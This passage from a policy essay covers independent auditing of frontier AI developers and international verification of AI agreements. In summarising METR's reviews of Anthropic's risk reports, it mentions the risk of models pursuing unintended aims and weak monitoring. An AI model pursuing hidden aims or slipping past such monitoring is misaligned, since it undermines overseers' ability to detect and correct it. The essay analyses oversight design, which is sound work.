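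Accenture's independence is doubtful. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer. In a letter published on the same day as the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to rely on evaluators that have no other significant business with them. Accenture seems to fail that test. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

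The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations and let them disagree in public. Anthropic has chosen three, which at least makes such disagreement possible. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board without going through management. They also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A developer could redact the evaluators' findings only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Some of these terms already appear in the AEF-1 standard, which METR and SecureBio have begun to use.

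METR is further from Anthropic commercially, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is still too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Amodei had cited bank regulators, some of whom place supervisors inside the banks they oversee, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

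As Gyges says, Anthropic could end the arrangement, and METR's right to publish only partly makes up for this. If METR lost its access, it could say so publicly, and customers, investors and legislators might react. The harm to Anthropic would depend entirely on their reaction, which would probably be weakest if the company had a believable excuse, such as a dispute over confidentiality.

### What METR could establish and publish

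METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months before its team moved in, and the reviews show how much its conclusions depended on access. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions lacked detail, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

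Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published its review of the original and an updated review, and told readers to start with the original. The public could therefore see what Anthropic had argued before anyone corrected it.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a narrower basis. It assessed for METR the danger that Anthropic's models would pursue aims the company hadn't intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, without the employee-like access that the company had just begun to give. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far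 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the internal report was still Anthropic's own account. A reviewer can find weak arguments in such a document, but has little chance of discovering an incident that the company left out of it.

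Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. But a veto right still makes published reviews less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked a less favorable one.

The terms had improved by November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out. METR had seen a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that the models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it also published the finding, awkward for a developer, that they had plausibly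 already crossed their early-warning threshold.

In all three reviews, METR's staff accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. The published reasoning was more useful to people outside the company than that verdict, because a certificate recording only the verdict would have shown three passes and left out the weak survey, the doubts about monitoring and the early-warning threshold.

### Levels of assurance

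The three reviews differed in how much the reviewers had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at the organisation as a whole, because testing a released model can miss dangers from one the company uses only internally. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

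At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make even fewer assumptions. An AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived its auditors about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so the paper recommends that philanthropists, governments and developers fund the research needed and run early pilots.

The October review probably belongs near the bottom of this scale, since the reviewers had only the company's own report. METR's embedded team could get much closer to AAL-2, but an evaluator with the same access as an employee can still miss whatever the company hides from its employees.

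The audit level matters a great deal if developers might cheat. In the example of the ten developers, a members' benefit had to be worth 14 to keep them honest if auditors caught half of all cheats. If a low-level audit caught only one in ten, the benefit would have to be worth 70. AAL-1 should work well for developers that make honest mistakes, but badly for one willing to lie to stay in the regime.

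Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire automatically once they stop holding. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review. This rule would discourage developers from leaving, because one that stopped admitting auditors would soon have no valid certificate, without anyone having to revoke it.

### The planned Standards Authority

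In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, the body still appears to be a plan.

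Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李 [Li]).

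As Li describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group think it lacks the resources for the job.

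FINRA is effective because American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker expelled from FINRA loses most of its business. The comparison between FINRA and the AI body leaves this out. Nobody has said what powers the AI body would have, and nothing announced so far would stop an expelled developer from carrying on as before.

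Membership is undecided too. Li reports that the first round of assessments probably won't cover Meta or the many developers of open models, though the Authority's standards might apply to them later if their models become capable enough. A voluntary body would probably struggle to enforce its standards against a company that never joined. Governments, insurers or large customers could help enforce them by requiring developers to use an auditor accredited by the Authority.

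That would also make the Authority's founders more powerful. They would help define a "frontier model", and so influence which of their competitors had to bear the cost of an audit. Some people in the industry already fear that the Authority will make it harder for new companies to enter the market, especially developers of open models. A low threshold would burden small companies that pose little danger, but a high one might miss a careless developer just behind the leaders.

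The Authority could have trouble staying independent of auditors as well as developers. The people the working group has considered as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's founder and one of the three reviewers who signed the October review. It isn't clear that anyone has approached her. If she became an adviser while still running METR, the head of an auditing organisation would be advising the body that accredits auditors.

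### Legal protection in return for certification

An industry body can improve its members' reputations, but only a government can change the law in their favour. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits by people their products had harmed (tort liability) if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI has republished, predicts that similar proposals will return.

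Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Certification by one of them would help a developer defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

Such a regime could work with full protection from lawsuits but fail with partial protection. Suppose lawsuits cost each of the ten developers an average of $20 million a year, and auditors catch half of all cheats. Full protection would be worth $20 million a year to each developer, enough for all ten to join and comply. Protection that halved the cost of lawsuits would be worth only $10 million, so all ten would still join, but they would cheat.

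Careful companies are usually the first to join an audit regime, but legal protection also attracts careless ones, which expect more lawsuits and so gain more from it. This is useful if the standard is strict, because careless companies have to improve before they qualify, but under a lax standard the state gives the most valuable protection to the most dangerous developer.

Under a liability shield, people who have suffered harm lose some or all of their right to compensation, whereas Nordhaus's climate tariff raises revenue for the countries that charge it. A fully protected developer also has little financial incentive to fix a danger that the standard overlooked. Connecticut's partial shield preserves more of that incentive but gives developers less reason to join, and any partial shield will involve the same trade-off.

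Developers value a liability shield mainly because it covers ordinary harms, since they don't expect to pay for the worst catastrophes anyway. A state could still make the shield conditional on checks for catastrophic risks. A developer might then let its models be tested for dangerous biological knowledge to save money on lawsuits about bad medical advice.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

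The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the bill. A developer can sensibly support such a law even if it would never have volunteered for audits on its own, because the law would bind its main American competitors too.

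Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would leave stronger state laws in force. The bill had not become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer.

Without binding standards, a verifier may be able to confirm only that a developer follows its own risk management plan, which might be poor. The power to block a model matters more in that case, because it lets the government act on a bad report even if the developer has broken no specific rule.

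Developers couldn't leave the regime, but they could usually choose and pay their verifier. A company that disliked its verifier's conclusions might therefore switch to a more accommodating one, and it would look as thoroughly audited to the public as before.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Advocates of competing private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that government rules go out of date. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to its safety goals. Dean Ball has argued for a related system he calls private governance, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his idea into model legislation. Verifiers would work close to the technology, and competition would push them to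 keep improving their methods.

The AI Frontiers essay objects that this competition may reward lax audits, because the customers are developers, who may want a quick and cheap pass.

An auditor can lose less money by keeping quiet about a serious flaw than by reporting it. In a hypothetical case, reporting the flaw leads the developer to hire someone else next year, which costs the auditor $4 million in future profits. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the flaw will come to light and cost it $15 million in business from other clients, an average loss of $3 million. Keeping quiet is therefore $1 million cheaper on average. This incentive can affect even an auditor that isn't corrupt, because it may decide that a doubtful result isn't worth another week of tests.

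Supporters of private verifiers can reply that a lax one would lose its licence, because the government would judge it by whether its clients met the safety goals. This is a good answer for common harms but not for catastrophes, which are too rare to expose a lax verifier quickly. If a verifier's clients keep releasing chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, the government will find out. But suppose a lax verifier lets the yearly risk of a catastrophe at each of five clients rise from 1% to 2%. The chance that all five get through the year without one falls only from 95% to 90%, so a regulator that waited for results could easily take many years to notice.

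The government could instead check the auditors' work directly. In the example, honesty becomes cheaper than dishonesty once the chance of discovery exceeds about 27%. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of American listed companies. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and impose a cooling-off period on people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Ball and one of Fathom's staff are among the paper's many contributors, who didn't necessarily endorse all of its claims.

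With a clearinghouse, developers would pay for audits but would not choose their auditors. They would contribute to a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training. The clearinghouse would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer and pay the bill. A developer could object to a particular auditor because of a conflict of interest, but not because it expected a harsh report. In the example, reporting the flaw would no longer cost the auditor $4 million, so the auditor would be better off reporting it even if the chance of discovery were tiny.

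Anthropic agrees with part of this. It pays Accenture directly, but says the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and that it is paying only because neither source exists yet. A pooled fund wouldn't be enough by itself, and taking away the developer's choice of auditor matters more than changing who pays. The auditor in the example stays quiet because the developer can replace it, which would still be true if a pooled fund paid the fee.

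The US Congress considered a similar idea for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to issuers, but the final law ordered a study first, and the board was never created.

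The clearinghouse would face further difficulties in AI. With so few qualified auditors, it might have only one or two suitable candidates for a given job. If developers ran it, they would indirectly regain their choice of auditor. In an opt-in regime, a developer assigned a strict auditor could leave, so the clearinghouse would keep payment separate from choice only if leaving would be worse for the developer than a harsh report.

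The AI Frontiers essay favours mandatory liability insurance because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk, whereas a verifier may gain a client by giving an undeserved pass. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of damage and believes the yearly risk is 1%. It expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the true risk is 5%, the expected payout is $50 million, so the insurer has good reason to investigate carefully before setting a price.

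Insurance handles medium-sized disasters better than the largest ones. An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage. A careless insurer could also collect premiums for years before anything went wrong. It would probably be best for insurers to price the harms they can afford to cover and for a clearinghouse to assign auditors to look for the rest.

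### Which schemes supply public findings

Of the schemes in the table, only Anthropic's embedded evaluators clearly supply findings that anyone can use. A rival developer can read METR's criticism of the staff survey and design a better one without paying or admitting an auditor. The evidence behind the findings is still partly a club good, since readers outside Anthropic and METR can't see the examples that changed the reviewers' minds about monitoring. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would make more of that evidence public.

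Legal protection for certified developers is a club benefit because the state can withhold it from those that don't qualify. This gives developers a reason to join a certification scheme and stay in it. The protection doesn't guarantee that audit findings become public, since a court can take account of a certificate without anyone publishing the report behind it. Legislators could make publication a condition of protection, which would then give developers a reason to help provide a public good.

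The Standards Authority has so far supplied neither a public good nor a club benefit. If it publishes its standards, any developer or auditor could use them freely, and its accreditation might become a club benefit if customers started to ask for it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is in a similar position. Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, which doesn't in itself oblige anyone to publish the results.

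Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, verifiers would report to the government rather than publish their findings, and developers would get no club benefit or other reward for complying. The Act might still make people safer than any of the other schemes, because it could compel careless developers to take part without having to attract them, and overseers could act on reports that the public never reads.

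Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour, and that developers must also have a duty to fix what the testers find. Anthropic's scheme has no such duty. METR can warn publicly that a model may have crossed its early-warning threshold, but Anthropic still decides how to respond.

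## Verification between states

A law like the FRONTIER Act could force American developers to accept auditors, but no legislature has that power over the United States or China. States only have to follow treaties they have joined, and most arms control treaties let them leave. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including both leading AI powers, can veto these decisions.

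Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle between states. A company that admits auditors risks its trade secrets, whereas a government may risk exposing AI that it uses for weapons and intelligence work. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because the evidence that a state is keeping the rules may also help an enemy attack it. They consider putting military AI hardware in shipping containers that both sides inspect and seal. The owner could move the containers to secret places while sensors inside confirmed that nobody had opened them. But a rival could set off a minor earthquake, note when each sensor registered it, and work out where the containers were.

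### The INF Treaty

Two nuclear agreements show how states have handled these problems. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* describes how they checked on each other. Each government gave the other the numbers, locations and technical details of its missiles, and updated these every six months. Inspectors checked the first list against what they found at the bases, watched the destruction of the missiles and made visits at short notice. Each side could also station inspectors at the gates of a missile plant on the other's territory. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

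Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, only the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect, but many other countries benefited. The Soviet SS-20 missile could reach Western Europe, North Africa, the Middle East and most of Asia, and people there became safer when the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s. The right to inspect was a club good with two members, while the removal of the missiles was an international public good. An AI treaty between the United States and China could likewise protect countries that took no part in inspections.

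Some countries besides the United States and the Soviet Union did contribute. West Germany promised to dismantle 72 of its own missiles if the two powers scrapped theirs, and countries that hosted American missiles had to let Soviet inspectors onto the bases.

The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after 13 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty and later identified the weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. By then there had been no inspections for over a decade. Inspectors might have missed the missile anyway, but without them other countries had to choose between believing American intelligence and believing Russian denials.

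### IAEA safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear programs on behalf of many countries at once. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Each government declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then compare the declarations with operating records, take measurements and samples, and install seals and cameras.

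IAEA checks can miss whatever a government does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. If a state has accepted the protocol, the IAEA may conclude that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Otherwise, it can normally vouch only for the material the state declared.

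The IAEA publishes a summary of its safeguards conclusions each year but keeps most of the evidence confidential. Any government can use the summary, for example to decide whether to worry about a neighbour or sell it a reactor. The published conclusions are therefore a public good, although the inspectors' time is rival, as it is for company auditors. The agency funds safeguards largely from assessed contributions, compulsory dues based mainly on countries' wealth. These work much like a levy on the ten developers, so the agency doesn't have to persuade each state to pay for checks that protect everyone.

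The often-proposed "IAEA for AI" would have to focus on different countries than the IAEA does. The IAEA's most thorough inspections are for states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. With AI, the states that most need checking are those with the most advanced models, so an agency that inspected every country except the United States and China would cover very little of the risk.

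The leaders would also worry about espionage. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

### What happened when states left

The INF Treaty and the NPT have almost the same exit clause. A party to the INF Treaty could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* explains. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons to the other parties and the Security Council. Under both treaties, the state that wants to leave decides whether events are serious enough.

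North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

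The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019 and suspended its obligations the same day because of Russia's breach. Russia suspended its own a month later. The notice period was meant to keep a departing state under the old rules while others prepared, but it failed to do so in both cases.

A treaty between two rivals is easier to negotiate than one among many states, but it ends if either party leaves. The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019, and NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records that Russia terminated the treaty that day. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. When North Korea left the NPT, by contrast, nearly 190 other states stayed.

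China never joined the INF Treaty. It benefited when the Soviet Union destroyed missiles that could have reached China, and it remained free to build its own. President Trump mentioned this freedom when he explained the US withdrawal. A free-rider can damage an agreement it never joined by giving a member a reason to leave. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have the same weakness if a third country caught up with them.

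The European countries that the treaty had protected couldn't save it. NATO supported the American decision and blamed Russia, according to the U.S. Department of War.

### How one state could check another's AI

Missiles are easier to count than computations. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check this without revealing either side's secrets. They call the state under examination the Prover and the state examining it the Verifier. One version works as follows:

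1. Both governments inspect the Prover's data centre. They install equipment at its boundary so that data can't enter or leave unnoticed.
2. The Prover trains or runs its models there in private.
3. The hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from the data. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data would produce a different string. The Verifier receives the commitments.
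4. Later, the Prover sends encrypted records of its work to a second data centre, preferably in a neutral country, which both governments oversee. The Verifier sends its secret tests there.
5. Computers in the neutral centre recalculate the strings from the records. If they match the commitments, the records are genuine.
6. The centre runs the tests on the records, tells both governments the result and erases the sensitive data.

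Suppose a treaty bans training on certain data about dangerous viruses. A government trains a model on the banned data and later submits a harmless dataset in its place. The harmless data produce the wrong strings, so the Verifier can detect the switch. If the government submits the real data, the tests should find the banned material. The government can refuse to submit anything, but the Verifier would see the refusal.

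The AI chips could produce the commitments, using the same kind of secure enclave that lets outsiders test a company's model. New devices that monitor traffic between machines in the data centre could also produce them. If states used both methods, cheating would require defeating two independent systems.

The two governments could also lock each new model with two digital keys, one held by each government. The Prover then couldn't use its model until the Verifier released its key. A government that had spent heavily on training would have good reason to answer the Verifier's questions quickly. But a hostile Verifier could delay a model that complied with the rules, so a state would probably accept this arrangement only if it also held a key to its rival's models.

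Some disputes may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor could examine the secret material inside the neutral centre and report a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from far away. But the assessor would still remember the material. In the most extreme version, the assessor would live and work in isolation for years afterwards, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

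### What exists and what is missing

Some of the scheme is already on sale, but its central component has yet to be built.

| Part | What exists | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Private computation | Leading AI chips support it | Protection against attacks by a great power |
| Commitments | The cryptography is mature, and existing chips can produce them | Devices that produce them for all of a data centre's internal traffic |
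| Hardware inspection | Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now | A way to check an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it |
| Neutral data centre | States could start building one now | Solutions to security problems that have no robust answer in public |
| Tests | Early versions | Tests reliable enough for a state to stake its security on |

Harack and colleagues think that states can't yet verify rules about data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They treat the neutral data centre as a major crux because several of their approaches depend on it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that computing facilities that rivals both trust will be easy to build. They say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

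A treaty could start with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections would show where a country's chips were but not how it was using them, so they would suit a limit on computing power better than a ban on a particular kind of model. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could help enforce such a ban, because insiders can reveal what kinds of models a developer is building and how.

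Even the full scheme has a large gap. Harack and colleagues accept that it can't by itself verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could slip in or out through them. AI agents now use such tools routinely, so the scheme is better suited to checking how a state trains its models than to monitoring everything its agents do afterwards.

### Hidden chips and the cost of leaving

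The Prover may also own chips that it never declared. Other states can look for hidden data centres by monitoring chip sales and electricity supplies, but they will probably miss some. Suppose a dangerous model would take three months to train on all of a country's AI chips. If the treaty covers 80% of them and the government trains the model secretly on the rest, the work takes 15 months, assuming that training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips:

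3 months ÷ 0.2 = 15 months

Partial coverage therefore gives rivals an extra year to discover the project. How much that helps depends on progress in AI algorithms, because a method that needs a fifth of the computing power would shorten the secret project to three months again.

If the government leaves the treaty openly, it can use all its chips and finish training the model in three months. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could make this harder by keeping some of their chips in neutral countries. If 40% were abroad and the host refused to return them, training on the other 60% would take five months. Rivals could move their chips gradually and in equal steps, so that neither had to trust the other with much at the start.

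This would work better than a notice period alone, since neither North Korea nor the United States kept to the old rules until its notice ran out. It would also give states that opt in a reason to stay. But a government that fears war will be reluctant to put two-fifths of its computing power out of reach, and the host country could come under pressure from either side. Spreading the chips across several hosts would reduce that risk.

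### Reasons for a state to take part

Good verification makes an agreement possible, but governments still need a reason to join. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would supervise its developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator was doing its job. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

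Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits national authorities. The United States can stop a country's airlines from operating in US territory if that country doesn't meet the standards.

Governments might lift their bans on popular AI products. To discourage this, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the bans a condition of certification, so that a government that let in uncertified products would risk its own access to other markets. Members could then abandon enforcement only by acting together, which reverses the usual free-rider problem.

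The organisation would learn less than a direct inspector because it would see the regulator's work rather than the models. States with secrets to protect would prefer this arrangement, but rivals that suspected them of cheating would not. The proposal also does not cover military AI, so dealing with an arms race would require a separate agreement.

Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Under it, states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Few companies can make the best chips, and chips are easier to stop at a border than software. Nuclear exporters have used a similar condition since 1992, when they agreed not to supply most countries that lacked full IAEA safeguards. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which suggests exporters may waive such a rule for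 an important customer.

Trade bans and chip controls would put little pressure on the leading states, the United States and China. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and American developers have a huge domestic market. China is developing its own chips. These measures could still stop developers from moving to countries with lax rules, but only if the leading states wanted an agreement.

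Scientific cooperation needs no penalties, because each side gets tools it can use for its own purposes. The 2025 study by Bucknall and colleagues found that research on verification and work on common protocols were the safest areas for rivals to cooperate on. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues go further and propose developing some of the technology in public, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. The methods would then be a public good, though the content of the tests would stay secret.

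| Route | What a state gains | States most likely to respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification backed by trade bans | Access to foreign markets | Those that export AI products | Little pressure on countries with large markets of their own |
| Chips only for certified states | Advanced chips | Those that can't make their own | Little pressure on the United States, and less on China as its chips improve |
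| Open scientific cooperation | Better verification tools | Rivals as well as allies | No obligation to use the tools |

Scientific cooperation is the most realistic place for the United States and China to start. It can't restrain either country, but it could remove the excuse that a treaty is impossible because nobody knows how to verify compliance.

### Whether governments want an agreement

Chatham House, a British think tank, describes cooperation on AI as nearly impossible now. In its account, the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and prefers not to regulate at all. China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers want access to the technology and fear being left behind, which has weakened their interest in strict rules. Chatham House suggests that lasting cooperation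 may come only after a crisis.

The Chinese objection is easier to answer with technology than the American one. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme so that the Verifier never sees the Prover's weights. China might still refuse, but would need a different reason. Better verification does less to change the American position as Chatham House describes it, because a government that doesn't want limits won't be persuaded by a more private way of checking them.

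Smaller powers now seem more willing to support strict rules than Chatham House suggests. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

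The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories could promise to explore an institution, but they couldn't give its inspectors access to the leading American or Chinese developers. Like a scheme made up only of careful developers, the group has many members but covers little of the risk. It has some influence over the supply of chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, but the leaders did not threaten to use that influence.

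Two days after the call, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for states to assess frontier models and carry out verification. A narrow ban may be the best first treaty, since no government would have to give up much to accept it.

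France, Japan and the UK did sign the later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted on 9 November. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and risk assessments. If they do, they will supply a public good that any country can use. But the developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the declaration creates no international inspectors.

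These events suggest that many governments will endorse verification as long as they don't expect to be inspected soon. A better sign of progress would be if the American or Chinese government invited foreign experts to inspect a single data centre. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, which may give the UK a chance to ask for such an invitation.

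### Who gets a say

The main complaint about an agreement limited to the leading powers is that countries without a frontier developer can't avoid the risk of an AI catastrophe, yet other countries can easily exclude them from the decisions. If Washington and Beijing agreed on an acceptable level of risk, people in Nairobi would have to live with that risk without having any say in it, and they would receive little of the profit.

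The argument for giving leading states extra influence is that they may otherwise not join, and an agreement without them protects nobody. The IAEA's statute reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues list other options, including votes weighted by national income, permanent seats and decisions by consensus, which in practice tend to favour powerful states. The organisation they propose would have a board that includes states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society.

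It would be reasonable to give the leaders a large say in how inspectors protect secrets, because the secrets are theirs. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

Formal membership may not give a small state any influence. After the Soviet Union broke up, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan inherited obligations under the INF Treaty, with one inspectable site each. The State Department records that they gave up attending the treaty commission's sessions and taking part in inspections. A country with no AI specialists could end up in the same position in an AI agency. The leaders who signed the September call asked for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help such a country.

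Enforcement can also shut out poorer states. A country might fail certification because it can't afford a competent regulator, even though it has nothing to hide. It would then lose access to chips that its hospitals and businesses need, and if nobody there was about to train a frontier model, cutting off the chips would have almost no effect on global risk.

But exempting all such countries would create a loophole. Developers could move to them, and running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation they propose could monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the capacity, and that it or another body could share safe AI technology. Exporters could also let uncertified countries buy enough chips for ordinary uses but too few for a frontier training run.

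The NPT offered states without nuclear weapons a similar bargain. They agreed not to acquire these weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept that promise. An AI treaty that limited newcomers but not the leaders would deserve the same complaint, and it would leave the most dangerous development unrestrained.

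## Emergency response to AI incidents

Even a well-verified treaty would not prevent every AI accident, and an accident might happen in a country that never joined. Responding to an accident involves detecting it, notifying the people it may affect, containing the harm, assisting those who can't cope alone, and investigating what happened and why.

| Function | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep outsiders from it? | Kind of good |
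|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Analysts' time is rival, but the warning they produce isn't. | Yes. Companies control their own logs. | Private service that produces a shareable warning |
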